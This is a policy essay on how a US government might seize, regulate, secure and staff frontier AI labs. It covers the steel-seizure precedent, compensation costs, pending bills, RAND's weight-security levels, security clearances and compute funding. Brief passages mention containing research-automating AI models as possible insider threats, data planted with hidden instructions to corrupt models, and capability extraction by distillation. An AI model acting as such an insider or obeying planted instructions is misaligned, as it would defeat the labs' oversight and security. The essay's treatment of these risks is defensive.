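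The companies went to court at once. On 9 April a judge refused to issue an immediate order blocking the seizure. On 29 April another judge, David Pine, ruled the seizure illegal, and the workers walked out. An appeals court suspended Pine's ruling the next day, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, began hearing it on 12 May, and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June, 55 days after his order. The government gave back the mills, and the strike that followed lasted more than seven weeks.

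In the main opinion, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Hugo Black held that the president needed authority from the Constitution or from Congress and had it from neither. Two statutes allowed seizures at the time, the 1948 provision and Title II of the DPA, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It had called the DPA procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. An official trying to secure a frontier model quickly might well have the same objection.

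Courts now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. When Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome may depend on events.
3. When the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers the Constitution gives him alone.

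Justice Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category of cases where the president's power is weakest. Congress had passed seizure laws with conditions attached, and in 1947 it had decided against a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

If the government seized an AI lab today without a statute, a court would probably treat the seizure as contrary to the will of Congress, as Justice Jackson treated Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) expire and kept only a provision that applies when a company refuses a government order. The government could reply that Congress has never addressed the seizure of an AI lab, so the case belongs in Jackson's "zone of twilight", where the president's authority is uncertain, and that a dangerous model is a graver emergency than a steel shortage. But Truman lost even though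 the country was fighting the Korean War.

Losing in court might matter less to the government this time, though. Truman held the steel mills for eight weeks and could then return them more or less as they were. Officials who held an AI lab for eight weeks could copy the weights and read the research notes. A judge could order them to delete the files, but they would still know what they had learned. The government could therefore lose the case and still get much of what it wanted from the model. An illegal seizure would do less to secure the staff, who could resign on the first day.

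### What would two labs cost?

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for property the government takes. This normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* put Anthropic's valuation at $900 billion in June 2026 and that of SpaceX, which owns xAI, at nearly $1.77 trillion in its planned share sale. Buying both at those prices would cost about $2.67 trillion. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included about $30.4 billion for all Defense Production Act activities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic alone would cost about 30 times that amount, and the two companies together about 88 times.

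This is a rough calculation. The SpaceX figure includes its rockets and satellites, which a government interested in AI would not need to buy. Both prices are six months old, and a court would use the value on the day of the taking. The government could not easily get a discount by threatening a lab and waiting for its value to fall, because courts try to ignore price changes caused by the planned taking. In practice, those changes would be very hard to separate from a general fall in AI shares.

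Temporary custody would cost less, but the government would still have to pay for it. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government owed money for taking over a coal mine in wartime, even though the owners had kept running it. Likewise, if the Army held a lab's models for two years, the government could not avoid paying on the grounds that the shareholders still had their shares.

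Compensation need not slow a lawful takeover, since the government does not have to pay in advance. Owners can sue for it afterwards, and such cases can take years. The cost is more likely to matter beforehand, when Congress has to decide whether to authorise the takeover.

### What Congress is considering

A compulsory licensing system needs a statute. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the courts would immediately have blocked an attempt to create such a system by executive order alone, and that this helps explain why the June order was voluntary.

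By early December 2026 there were three serious bills on frontier AI, and none had passed. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. It began as part of a 269-page draft in June, and its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, which is quick for Congress. As introduced, it would have required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it without formal support from her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

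Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations to check the models.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside the labs to test models before anyone, including the lab's own staff, used them. It would also let the testing centre CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into building them, and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. No existing power comes close. Under the Act, the government could go beyond vetoing releases and direct what happens inside a lab, though the lab would keep its weights and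 choose its own staff.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for advice on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if the next Congress passed the Act on its first day, most of it would not take effect until July 2028.

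Other proposals focus on emergencies. A House bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some circumstances (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill-switch bill in September, but Stanciuc found no timetable at the time for a vote on it or on two other Senate AI bills (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

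A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn referred to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads this as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan, which seems right because the phrase alone does not authorise any action.

### Would these laws survive the Constitution?

The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle to controlling research. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal court agreed that its source code was speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect algorithms, which researchers use to communicate with each other, but not weights, which are closer to a machine part. If so, the government could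 restrict the release of a model much more easily than it could restrict a paper explaining how to build it.

Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for models to survive even if a court treats models as speech, as long as developers get proper procedures and a chance to appeal. Classifying research would be harder to defend in court. It would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before anyone has spoken, and the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher favour strong limits on dangerous AI, which makes their doubts about classification somewhat more credible.

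The nuclear precedent leaves open whether a government could block the publication of AI research. In March 1979 a judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper published similar information. It had delayed one magazine's article by six months, on a subject already covered by a secrecy law from Congress. No such law covers AI research, and the danger of any one paper would be harder to prove.

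The other objection is that a strict enough rule amounts to taking property without paying for it. Courts usually weigh how much value the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of rule it is. If the government barred a lab from selling its best model, the lab could point to billions of dollars in training costs. The government would reply that the lab still had its other products, that safety rules often make products unsellable, and that anyone who invested after the summer of 2026 knew the risk.

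Trade secrets raise a similar problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that they are property, but held that a company had no claim over data it gave to a regulator knowing that the law allowed disclosure. The government would therefore be in a stronger position if it set clear disclosure rules before labs submitted their data. Putting evaluators inside labs, as the SAFE AI Act would do, would be harder to defend. In 2021 the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land, although it left room for health and safety inspections. The government would have to argue that testing a model is a similar kind of inspection.

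A takings objection is less of a threat than a free-speech objection to a government that wants to act quickly, because a free-speech ruling can stop a law from operating. A lab that won a takings case would usually get money, perhaps years later, while the restriction stayed in force.

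## How long would it take to secure the labs against a hostile state?

Nobody has yet built a system that could protect a working frontier model from the best hackers of a major power. A group of security specialists is designing one and hopes to have it ready in 2028 or 2029. Until such a system exists, a foreign intelligence service might steal a copy of a model that a government had taken into custody.

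Nobody could recall a stolen copy of a model as the US government recalled Fable 5, and whoever held it could remove its safeguards. It would also be far cheaper to run than to train. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief could have used such a model to write about 750 words for less than half a cent. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had already leaked permanently.

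### The five security levels

RAND grouped attackers by their skill and resources, and described a security level (SL) to match each group.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Sensible passwords and two-step login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good standard practice everywhere, with the weights on a few monitored systems |
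| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, with protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; eight layers |

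The gap between the top two levels, SL4 and SL5, is large. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about how fast AI might develop, estimates that an SL4 attack would involve about 100 people, a budget of up to $10 million and a year of work. An SL5 attack might involve 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years.

Even SL5 does not guarantee protection from these operations. RAND defined it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them, which is weaker wording than the "likely" it used for the other four levels.

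### Where the labs stand

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. In a talk in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the non-profit SL5 Task Force, estimated that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have started on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. But that July, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that no company met SL3.

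The newest evidence comes from security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) places both companies at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as putting both below SL3. Either way, they could probably keep out criminals but not a determined state.

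So the two leading labs seem to have climbed less than one level in 18 months, and SL4 and SL5 are much harder to reach than SL3. These are different people's judgements on a rough scale, so actual progress could be somewhat faster or slower. Many frontier labs now use RAND's work as their standard, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), so ignorance of the scale doesn't explain the slow progress.

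Meanwhile, attackers are improving. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability. A criminal group with a similar model might be able to carry out attacks that once required a state. A lab that didn't improve its defences would then fall to a lower level on RAND's scale.

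The companies also have weak incentives to spend more. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and that a lab that invests heavily in security will fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

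This is an argument for making the labs do it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat lab security as a national-security responsibility and not as a private business decision. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways of getting labs to adopt common standards, based partly on how the US regulates nuclear plants, chemical works and health care:

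- Compulsory standards would offer the best chance of stopping states, but they need a new law from Congress.
- Conditions on federal contracts need no new law, but they would bind only companies that want to sell to the government.
- An industry certificate would probably have weaker requirements, because companies could decline to take part.
- Voluntary co-operation would help only in some areas, and only at the labs that chose it.

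The strongest option is therefore also the slowest to start. A president who wanted to act quickly would probably begin with contracts, which give the government some leverage over any lab that wants to sell to it.

### How many years to SL5?

Published estimates run from about two years to about five, and most of them are closer to targets than to forecasts.

RAND's 2024 report says only that some measures "may require years to implement". The five-year figure comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security staff, which suggested that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development and a massive investment. Nevo proposed a national sprint of two to three years, led by the White House, with tens of billions of dollars for secure data centres. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work needed to happen in one to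 two years, although her task force was allowing itself three.

The SL5 Task Force now aims for labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning that a lab could switch to it within six months of deciding to. A lab that decided at the end of 2028 would be working at SL5 by mid-2029. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with help from security staff at the labs and former government officials. The task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that without a special effort, AI will probably be automating AI research before labs have the option of SL5.

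These estimates are less independent than they look, because Nevo led the RAND study, the Task Force took its goal from that study, and Thiergart leads the Task Force. They also all depend on somebody starting the slow parts early. If the five-year figure is right and serious work starts only now, the labs will reach SL5 at the end of 2031.

### What takes the time

The March standard covers only requirements with long lead times, because nobody could add them quickly later. Thiergart and colleagues do not say how long each one takes, so the order below, slowest first, is an estimate.

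| Requirement | Could an existing data centre add it? | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips with built-in protections | Only by replacing its chips | Chipmakers have to design the protections in |
| Hardened buildings | Partly; full shielding probably means building anew | Construction, power and official approval |
| Isolated networks | Mostly | Labs must change how they train and run models |
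| Staff vetting | Yes | Private employers can check only so much |
| Trusted software | Yes | There is a huge amount of code |

An SL5 chip has to protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around it or has physical access to the hardware. It needs its own secure store for keys, memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted links to other chips and a way to block unapproved code. Current chips meet only some of these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the host's processor for part of its protection, and commercial chipmakers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

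Chips will probably take the longest to secure because extra money speeds them up the least. A company can finish a building sooner by paying builders to work nights, but it cannot add a circuit to a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues say the security features take years to develop and that buyers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. Buyers also have little leverage because so few companies make these chips, as FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out.

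A lab might avoid this by restricting its existing chips to bundles of operations it had already checked for leaks, which would not require the chipmaker's help. But this would complicate the work, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether it would suit everything a lab does with its models. If it did, buildings would then take the longest.

The standard for buildings draws on the rules for rooms where American officials read their most secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken, windowless enclosure, shielded so that radio signals can't escape. People enter through two sets of locked doors, and nobody works inside alone.

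*Compute at Scale* (2023) found that builders typically finished large, ordinary data centres in under a year, and faster when there was less security to install. The wait for a grid connection is now much longer than it used to be. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a developer that generates its own power and orders the equipment carefully could have a first site running in about 24 months.

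A secure site would take longer because nobody has built one. Nevo wants a feasibility study first, then small pilot sites, then full-scale ones that the government would own and run with private partners. If the study took six months, the pilots a year and the main construction two years, the total would be three and a half years, so some stages would have to overlap to fit his sprint. Even without the full-scale sites, the pilots could run models, though not train them from scratch, and could house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after a lab had trained it.

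How much a government could reuse depends on which physical protections are needed, and experts disagree about that. Guards, alarms, locked entrances and shielded cabinets can be added to an existing data centre. Shielding a whole building is much harder to do after it is built, and the standard wants it in the original design wherever practicable. When RAND consulted specialists in 2025, some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that such physical measures were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. If the doubters are right, a government could probably save a year or more by upgrading the data centres it already has access to.

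At SL5 the lab's network has no connection to the outside world. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the models and run only approved code. The hardware caps how much data can leave an enclave.

The cap works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. If the weights take up two terabytes and the cap is one megabit per second, copying them out would take about 185 days, even if nobody noticed. The same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of text every second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a product with millions of users.

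Much of this is possible in an existing data centre, but it would disrupt how labs train models. A lab that spreads one training run over several sites has to keep moving huge amounts of data between them. The draft standard would require staff to carry that data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make such training infeasible, and they are asking for better ideas.

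Labs also have few ready-made rules to follow. FAI compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of AI training and found that they were written for other kinds of computing. Ordinary data centres mostly monitor the traffic coming in and going out, but most of the traffic in a training cluster is between the chips, where there is often nowhere to inspect it. FAI recommended adapting an existing federal standard, which is also what the Task Force did.

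Staff vetting can start immediately, without waiting for construction. The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and requires interviews with candidates and their referees for the top two. It also requires two people to approve any critical operation on a protected model.

A company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and some US states, including California and Illinois, restrict how employers may monitor their staff. Thiergart and colleagues think labs may need classified contracts or new legal powers to vet staff properly. Labs could use government clearances instead, but Thiergart considers them too slow for the industry, and a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens.

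**Software.** RAND's version of SL5 allows a lab to use only software that it wrote itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. *Implications of the AI security gap* guesses that a list of the programs one lab's researchers use would be longer than the article itself. Nevo notes that a leading lab's code can contain billions of lines, and wants defence agencies to develop tools that check and rewrite it automatically.

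The time needed may be falling fastest here, because AI models are now good at finding flaws in code. But nobody knows how long it will take to secure the outside data that labs have to feed their models. Some of it could contain hidden instructions or material meant to corrupt the model, and nobody can yet detect this reliably when the attacker is skilled. The standard requires labs to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, but Thiergart and colleagues say that fully solving the problem will take research breakthroughs.

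All five strands can run in parallel, and RAND advised any organisation that has to climb several levels within a few years to start the slow measures before finishing the easy ones. The total time is therefore roughly that of the slowest strand, plus the time to bring everything together and switch over. If chipmakers started in January 2027 and took three years, and the switch took another six months, the labs would reach SL5 in mid-2030, a year or more after the Task Force's aim. To meet that aim, either the chipmakers must already be well under way or the workaround must be good enough.

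Government involvement would shorten some of this. Companies without government contracts cannot buy the encryption equipment that the National Security Agency certifies for classified networks, or use the Pentagon's programme for trusted chip factories. Agencies could also vet staff and test the defences with methods that commercial testers don't have. But they would have to wait as long as everyone else for a new generation of chips.

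### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

SL5 is mostly about guarding the weights, but a rival state could also steal algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better, and use them to build its own models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists to work out what it would take to prevent this.

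Insights are harder to protect than weights, which are a huge file that a lab can keep on a few servers. An insight may be in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who has worked with it, and some are short enough to explain over the phone. Even an idea as valuable as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough that someone could have revealed it in casual conversation. The specialists worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something, and good computer security does little to prevent such leaks.

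Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of ideas would gain about as much as from tripling its supply of chips. Stolen ideas can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while stolen weights provide a single model, though one that works immediately. Using the ideas requires chips, data and good engineers, so they are much more useful to China than to a criminal gang.

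Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for insights to match the five for weights. The main method is compartmentalisation, or dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second level, labs simply make a habit of telling only the teams that need to know. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments or work on the insights from home. Researchers face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this level to have the longest lead times, as secure buildings alone could take years, and they think that isolating insights completely may be infeasible.

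A government that took over a lab could not recover ideas that had already leaked. But insights go out of date, sometimes within weeks, so securing the lab late would still protect its next discoveries. It would make sense to secure the weights first and restrict access most tightly on a few new projects, because securing everything the lab already knows would be slow and much of it has probably spread.

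### What security costs in research speed

SL5 would slow research, but the size of the slowdown is hard to estimate because no frontier lab has worked that way. Researchers could not write and try out code directly on the most protected models, since every program would need testing and approval first. They also could not use wireless devices or video calls in the secure areas. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI labs' productivity prohibitively, and she doubts that top engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

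The experts RAND consulted disagreed more about whether the protection was worth it than about these facts. Whether they wanted strong security or stressed its expense, most accepted that it was both needed and expensive. In the 2024 study, some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

A lab might accept a large slowdown to protect its models from theft. Suppose it is six months ahead of a foreign rival and security makes its research 25% slower. If the rival matches the lab's old pace, it catches up in two years. If it steals the lab's best model, it catches up that day. The slowdown is therefore worth accepting if a theft is likely within those two years, but wasted if nobody was going to try. A lab would still resent being the only one to slow down, because its American competitors would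 catch up on the same schedule.

Labs can limit how much security slows research. The standard applies its strictest rules only inside the weight enclaves and lets researchers run experiments more freely in the rest of the isolated network. Nevo proposes developing the tools and building the facilities now but waiting to use them until a model justifies slowing research. I find this convincing for chips and buildings.

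 It works less well for staff, because people need practice with new habits before an emergency.

Automation could reduce the burden further. The Task Force designed SL5 mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own research. AI systems that do research would not need to commute, and a lab that relied on them could give far fewer people access. But Thiergart warns that labs will have to treat these models as possible insider threats, so they will need to contain the models as well as keep spies out.

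### Can anything in daily use be made proof against a state?

Some security experts think SL5 is out of reach however long the labs are given. In RAND's 2024 interviews, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operations. A model that millions of people use needs some network connection, and RAND thought it was not feasible, with the products and methods then available, to defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state.

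One reply is that security doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Thiergart argues that labs can at least make theft much more expensive. If an attack takes 1,000 people several years, a state can mount it against only a few targets, and the stolen model may be obsolete by the time the attack succeeds. This reply is good if the aim is to keep a lead, but weaker if a single stolen copy could do catastrophic harm.

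A lab could also sell an older or weaker model from ordinary data centres and keep its strongest one on the isolated network for research. The March standard was written with roughly this arrangement in mind, since Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research inside the lab. RAND hoped that new devices with very narrow connections would eventually let labs serve customers from SL5 as well, but somebody still has to develop them. In 2025 Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a lab could run models for users at SL5 at all.

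Selling access to a model also gives away some of its capabilities, even if the weights are never stolen. In September 2026 three US security agencies said that six Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This produces an imitation rather than a copy, but securing the weights would not prevent it.

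The sceptics are therefore probably right about models on public sale, at least for the next few years. Their case is weaker for a model that a lab uses only internally, because the isolated network and the cap on outgoing data can protect it. A state that wanted exclusive control of a frontier model would have to keep it off the market and fund it some other way.

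## Could a government staff, pay for and run frontier AI development?

The US government could probably afford to run a frontier lab, and it could probably keep the research going if it kept the lab's managers. Finding enough people cleared to do the work would be harder. A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average, and many researchers could not get one because they are not US citizens.

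### How long clearances take

A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information, usually at the Secret or the higher Top Secret level. A lab's staff would need clearances if the government took custody of the models and classified the work on them. An applicant fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, and an official decides whether to trust the person.

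The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs most of the government's background checks. At a meeting on 2 September 2026, a date that ExecutiveGov gives, DCSA officials told contractors how long their employees were waiting. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, published the averages in days:

| Level | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
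|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

At both levels the decision takes longer than the investigation, so extra investigators would solve less than half of the problem.

The figures for the whole executive branch look better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* shows an average of 148 days in early 2026 for the tier that includes Top Secret, against a target of 75, but this excludes the slowest tenth of cases. The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) also found significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data, so none of these averages is exact.

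A determined government could shorten the wait by putting a lab's staff at the front of the queue. DCSA had more than 152,000 investigations pending in mid-2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. A lab of 5,000 people would add about 3% to that, so prioritising all of them would not delay anyone else much.

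Some people could also start before their full check was finished. About 80% of the workers the government vets begin their jobs on a preliminary determination, a quick decision based on fingerprints and a few database searches. In the spring of 2026, these decisions took 24 days on average for the most sensitive tier. Anyone who needs to see classified material before the full check is finished must also have an interim clearance. Under US federal regulations for contractors (eCFR), the government can grant one only if nothing adverse has turned up, and it normally lasts a year at most. An interim clearance can cover Top Secret material, but the agencies that run intelligence and "special access" programmes decide for themselves whether to accept it. A national AI project would probably be one of those programmes, so the speed of this route would depend on how much risk its security officers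 would tolerate.

The same rules make it hard for a lab to prepare, because a contractor may request clearances only for the minimum number of employees who need them for classified work and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Federal regulations also require the company to have its own clearance before any employee can see classified material, and officials check whether foreign investors could influence the company. OpenAI has a contract for classified systems, so it has presumably met these company-level requirements for at least part of its business.

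### The researchers who cannot get one

Non-citizens cannot hold a US security clearance, even an interim one. A contractor can ask for a "limited access authorization" for a foreigner with rare skills that a project urgently needs, if no suitable American is readily available. The authorization does not cover Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything the government has not approved for release to the person's own country, so it would give a Chinese researcher access to almost nothing useful.

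Nobody has published a count of the non-citizens at the frontier labs. The best-known estimate comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security. Gladstone spent a year studying how a government-backed project could work and interviewed more than 100 people. One of them, a senior researcher at a leading lab, said that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were foreign-born, and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals.

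All 11 researchers Meta named for its superintelligence team in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reported that immigrants had founded or co-founded 25 of 42 leading American AI start-ups. But all these figures count people by where they were born, and immigrants who have become citizens can get clearances. It seems a plausible guess that a third to a half of research staff are not citizens.

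The case for keeping foreign staff out is that their home governments can put pressure on them. Harris and Harris's intelligence sources described China threatening people's relatives at home, with punishments escalating from worse career prospects to imprisonment. Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Their sources are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check these claims. The worry extends beyond China. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly planting a recording device in its headquarters. He had lived in the US for over a decade and had a green card.

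Excluding foreigners would be a crude way to deal with this. Harris and Harris say China also pressures some American citizens with family there, and the citizenship rule would not exclude them. It would, however, remove thousands of people nobody has reason to suspect, some of whom would take their knowledge to a competitor. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that Chinese companies and universities now offer frontier work that researchers once had to go abroad for. Its newer study, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, found in September 2026 that the US and China were both pulling further ahead in attracting top researchers. An American ban would give up part of that advantage.

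Even people who are very worried about spying want a way to keep foreign staff. Harris and Harris recommend expanding limited access and building a faster vetting system, run partly by private firms, that would use public data and foreign-language sources the present one ignores. They think an executive order could probably establish it. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) also argues for vetting people according to risk. An official at OpenAI has asked for a faster path to citizenship for such workers, which would solve the legal problem but not settle whom to trust.

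The government could also avoid clearances by leaving the work unclassified and controlling access through export licences. It did this more or less by accident with the June order against Anthropic, which let the company's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again after two weeks (Reddie, 2026). That is far quicker than eight months, but nothing in the public record shows that anyone vetted those employees individually in the meantime.

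### A core team of 500

Suppose the government takes custody of a lab with 5,000 employees and wants a core team of 500 with Top Secret access. If 40% of the staff are not citizens, and 10% of the citizens refuse to apply or fail the security check, 2,700 people remain, more than five times the size of the core team.

But the government would want 500 particular people, the ones who know how to train the best model. If half of them are not citizens, and the citizens drop out at the same 10% rate, only 225 remain. The government would have to find 275 replacements elsewhere in the lab or outside it. If two-thirds of the original team are not citizens, only 150 remain.

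| Route | Time until the people who can qualify have access |
|---|---|
| Interim clearances, if as quick as preliminary determinations | About 1 month |
| Full Top Secret, at the government-wide pace for the fastest 90% | About 5 months |
| Full Top Secret, at the average for contractors | About 8 months |
| The original 500, non-citizens included | Impossible under current rules |

The replacements would also need time to learn the job. If that takes three months after they get access, on the quickest route the lab would have a depleted team after one month and a full one after four. On the ordinary route it would have a full team after about 11 months. Some applicants would wait much longer than average, so the lab should apply for more than 500 people, but the rule about minimum numbers discourages that.

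The share of non-citizens matters more than the processing time, because a government can speed up paperwork by spending money and accepting more risk but cannot quickly train 275 people to replace the best in the field. AI systems that do much of the research themselves would reduce the number of people needed and could eventually make this problem much smaller.

### Would the others stay?

Even staff who are cleared might leave. Harris and Harris write that real security for a project like this would include monitoring staff communications, inspecting their personal phones and investigating where their relatives live. They accept that this would slow research and frustrate researchers.

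Two well-known revolts by AI company staff suggest different things about how readily they would leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board soon gave way. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Only about a dozen reportedly resigned, but Google let the contract lapse.

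OpenAI's employees had a job offer from Microsoft and a lot of money at stake in the company's shares. If the government took over one lab, its staff could move to another. Fewer would probably leave if it took over every lab, because their alternatives would be a university, a foreign company or retirement. Some researchers would welcome a national project, especially if they thought a rival state was close behind. Before acting, a government would find it very hard to estimate how many people would leave.

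Staff would leave over pay if they had to become civil servants. The general federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. This is a strong reason to keep staff on a company's payroll.

### Money and computing power

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have told investors they expect to spend a combined total of more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly data centres. The US national defence budget for the year is about $1 trillion, and most of it is already committed to wages, maintenance and weapons. The government could not match this spending without a huge new appropriation.

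A government would not have to match the four companies' spending, because most of their data centres are for ordinary customers. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of US national income. The same share today would be about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four companies are spending. A gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs very roughly $50 billion including the chips, so $125 billion would buy about two and a half gigawatts, or less if the buildings had to be secured against foreign spies. That is enough for a serious frontier project, although the country's private companies together would still have far more computing power.

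In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the upper limit in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* It assumed a project that pooled the country's AI chips and received funding similar to that of those earlier programmes as a share of the economy. It concluded that by the end of 2027 such a project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

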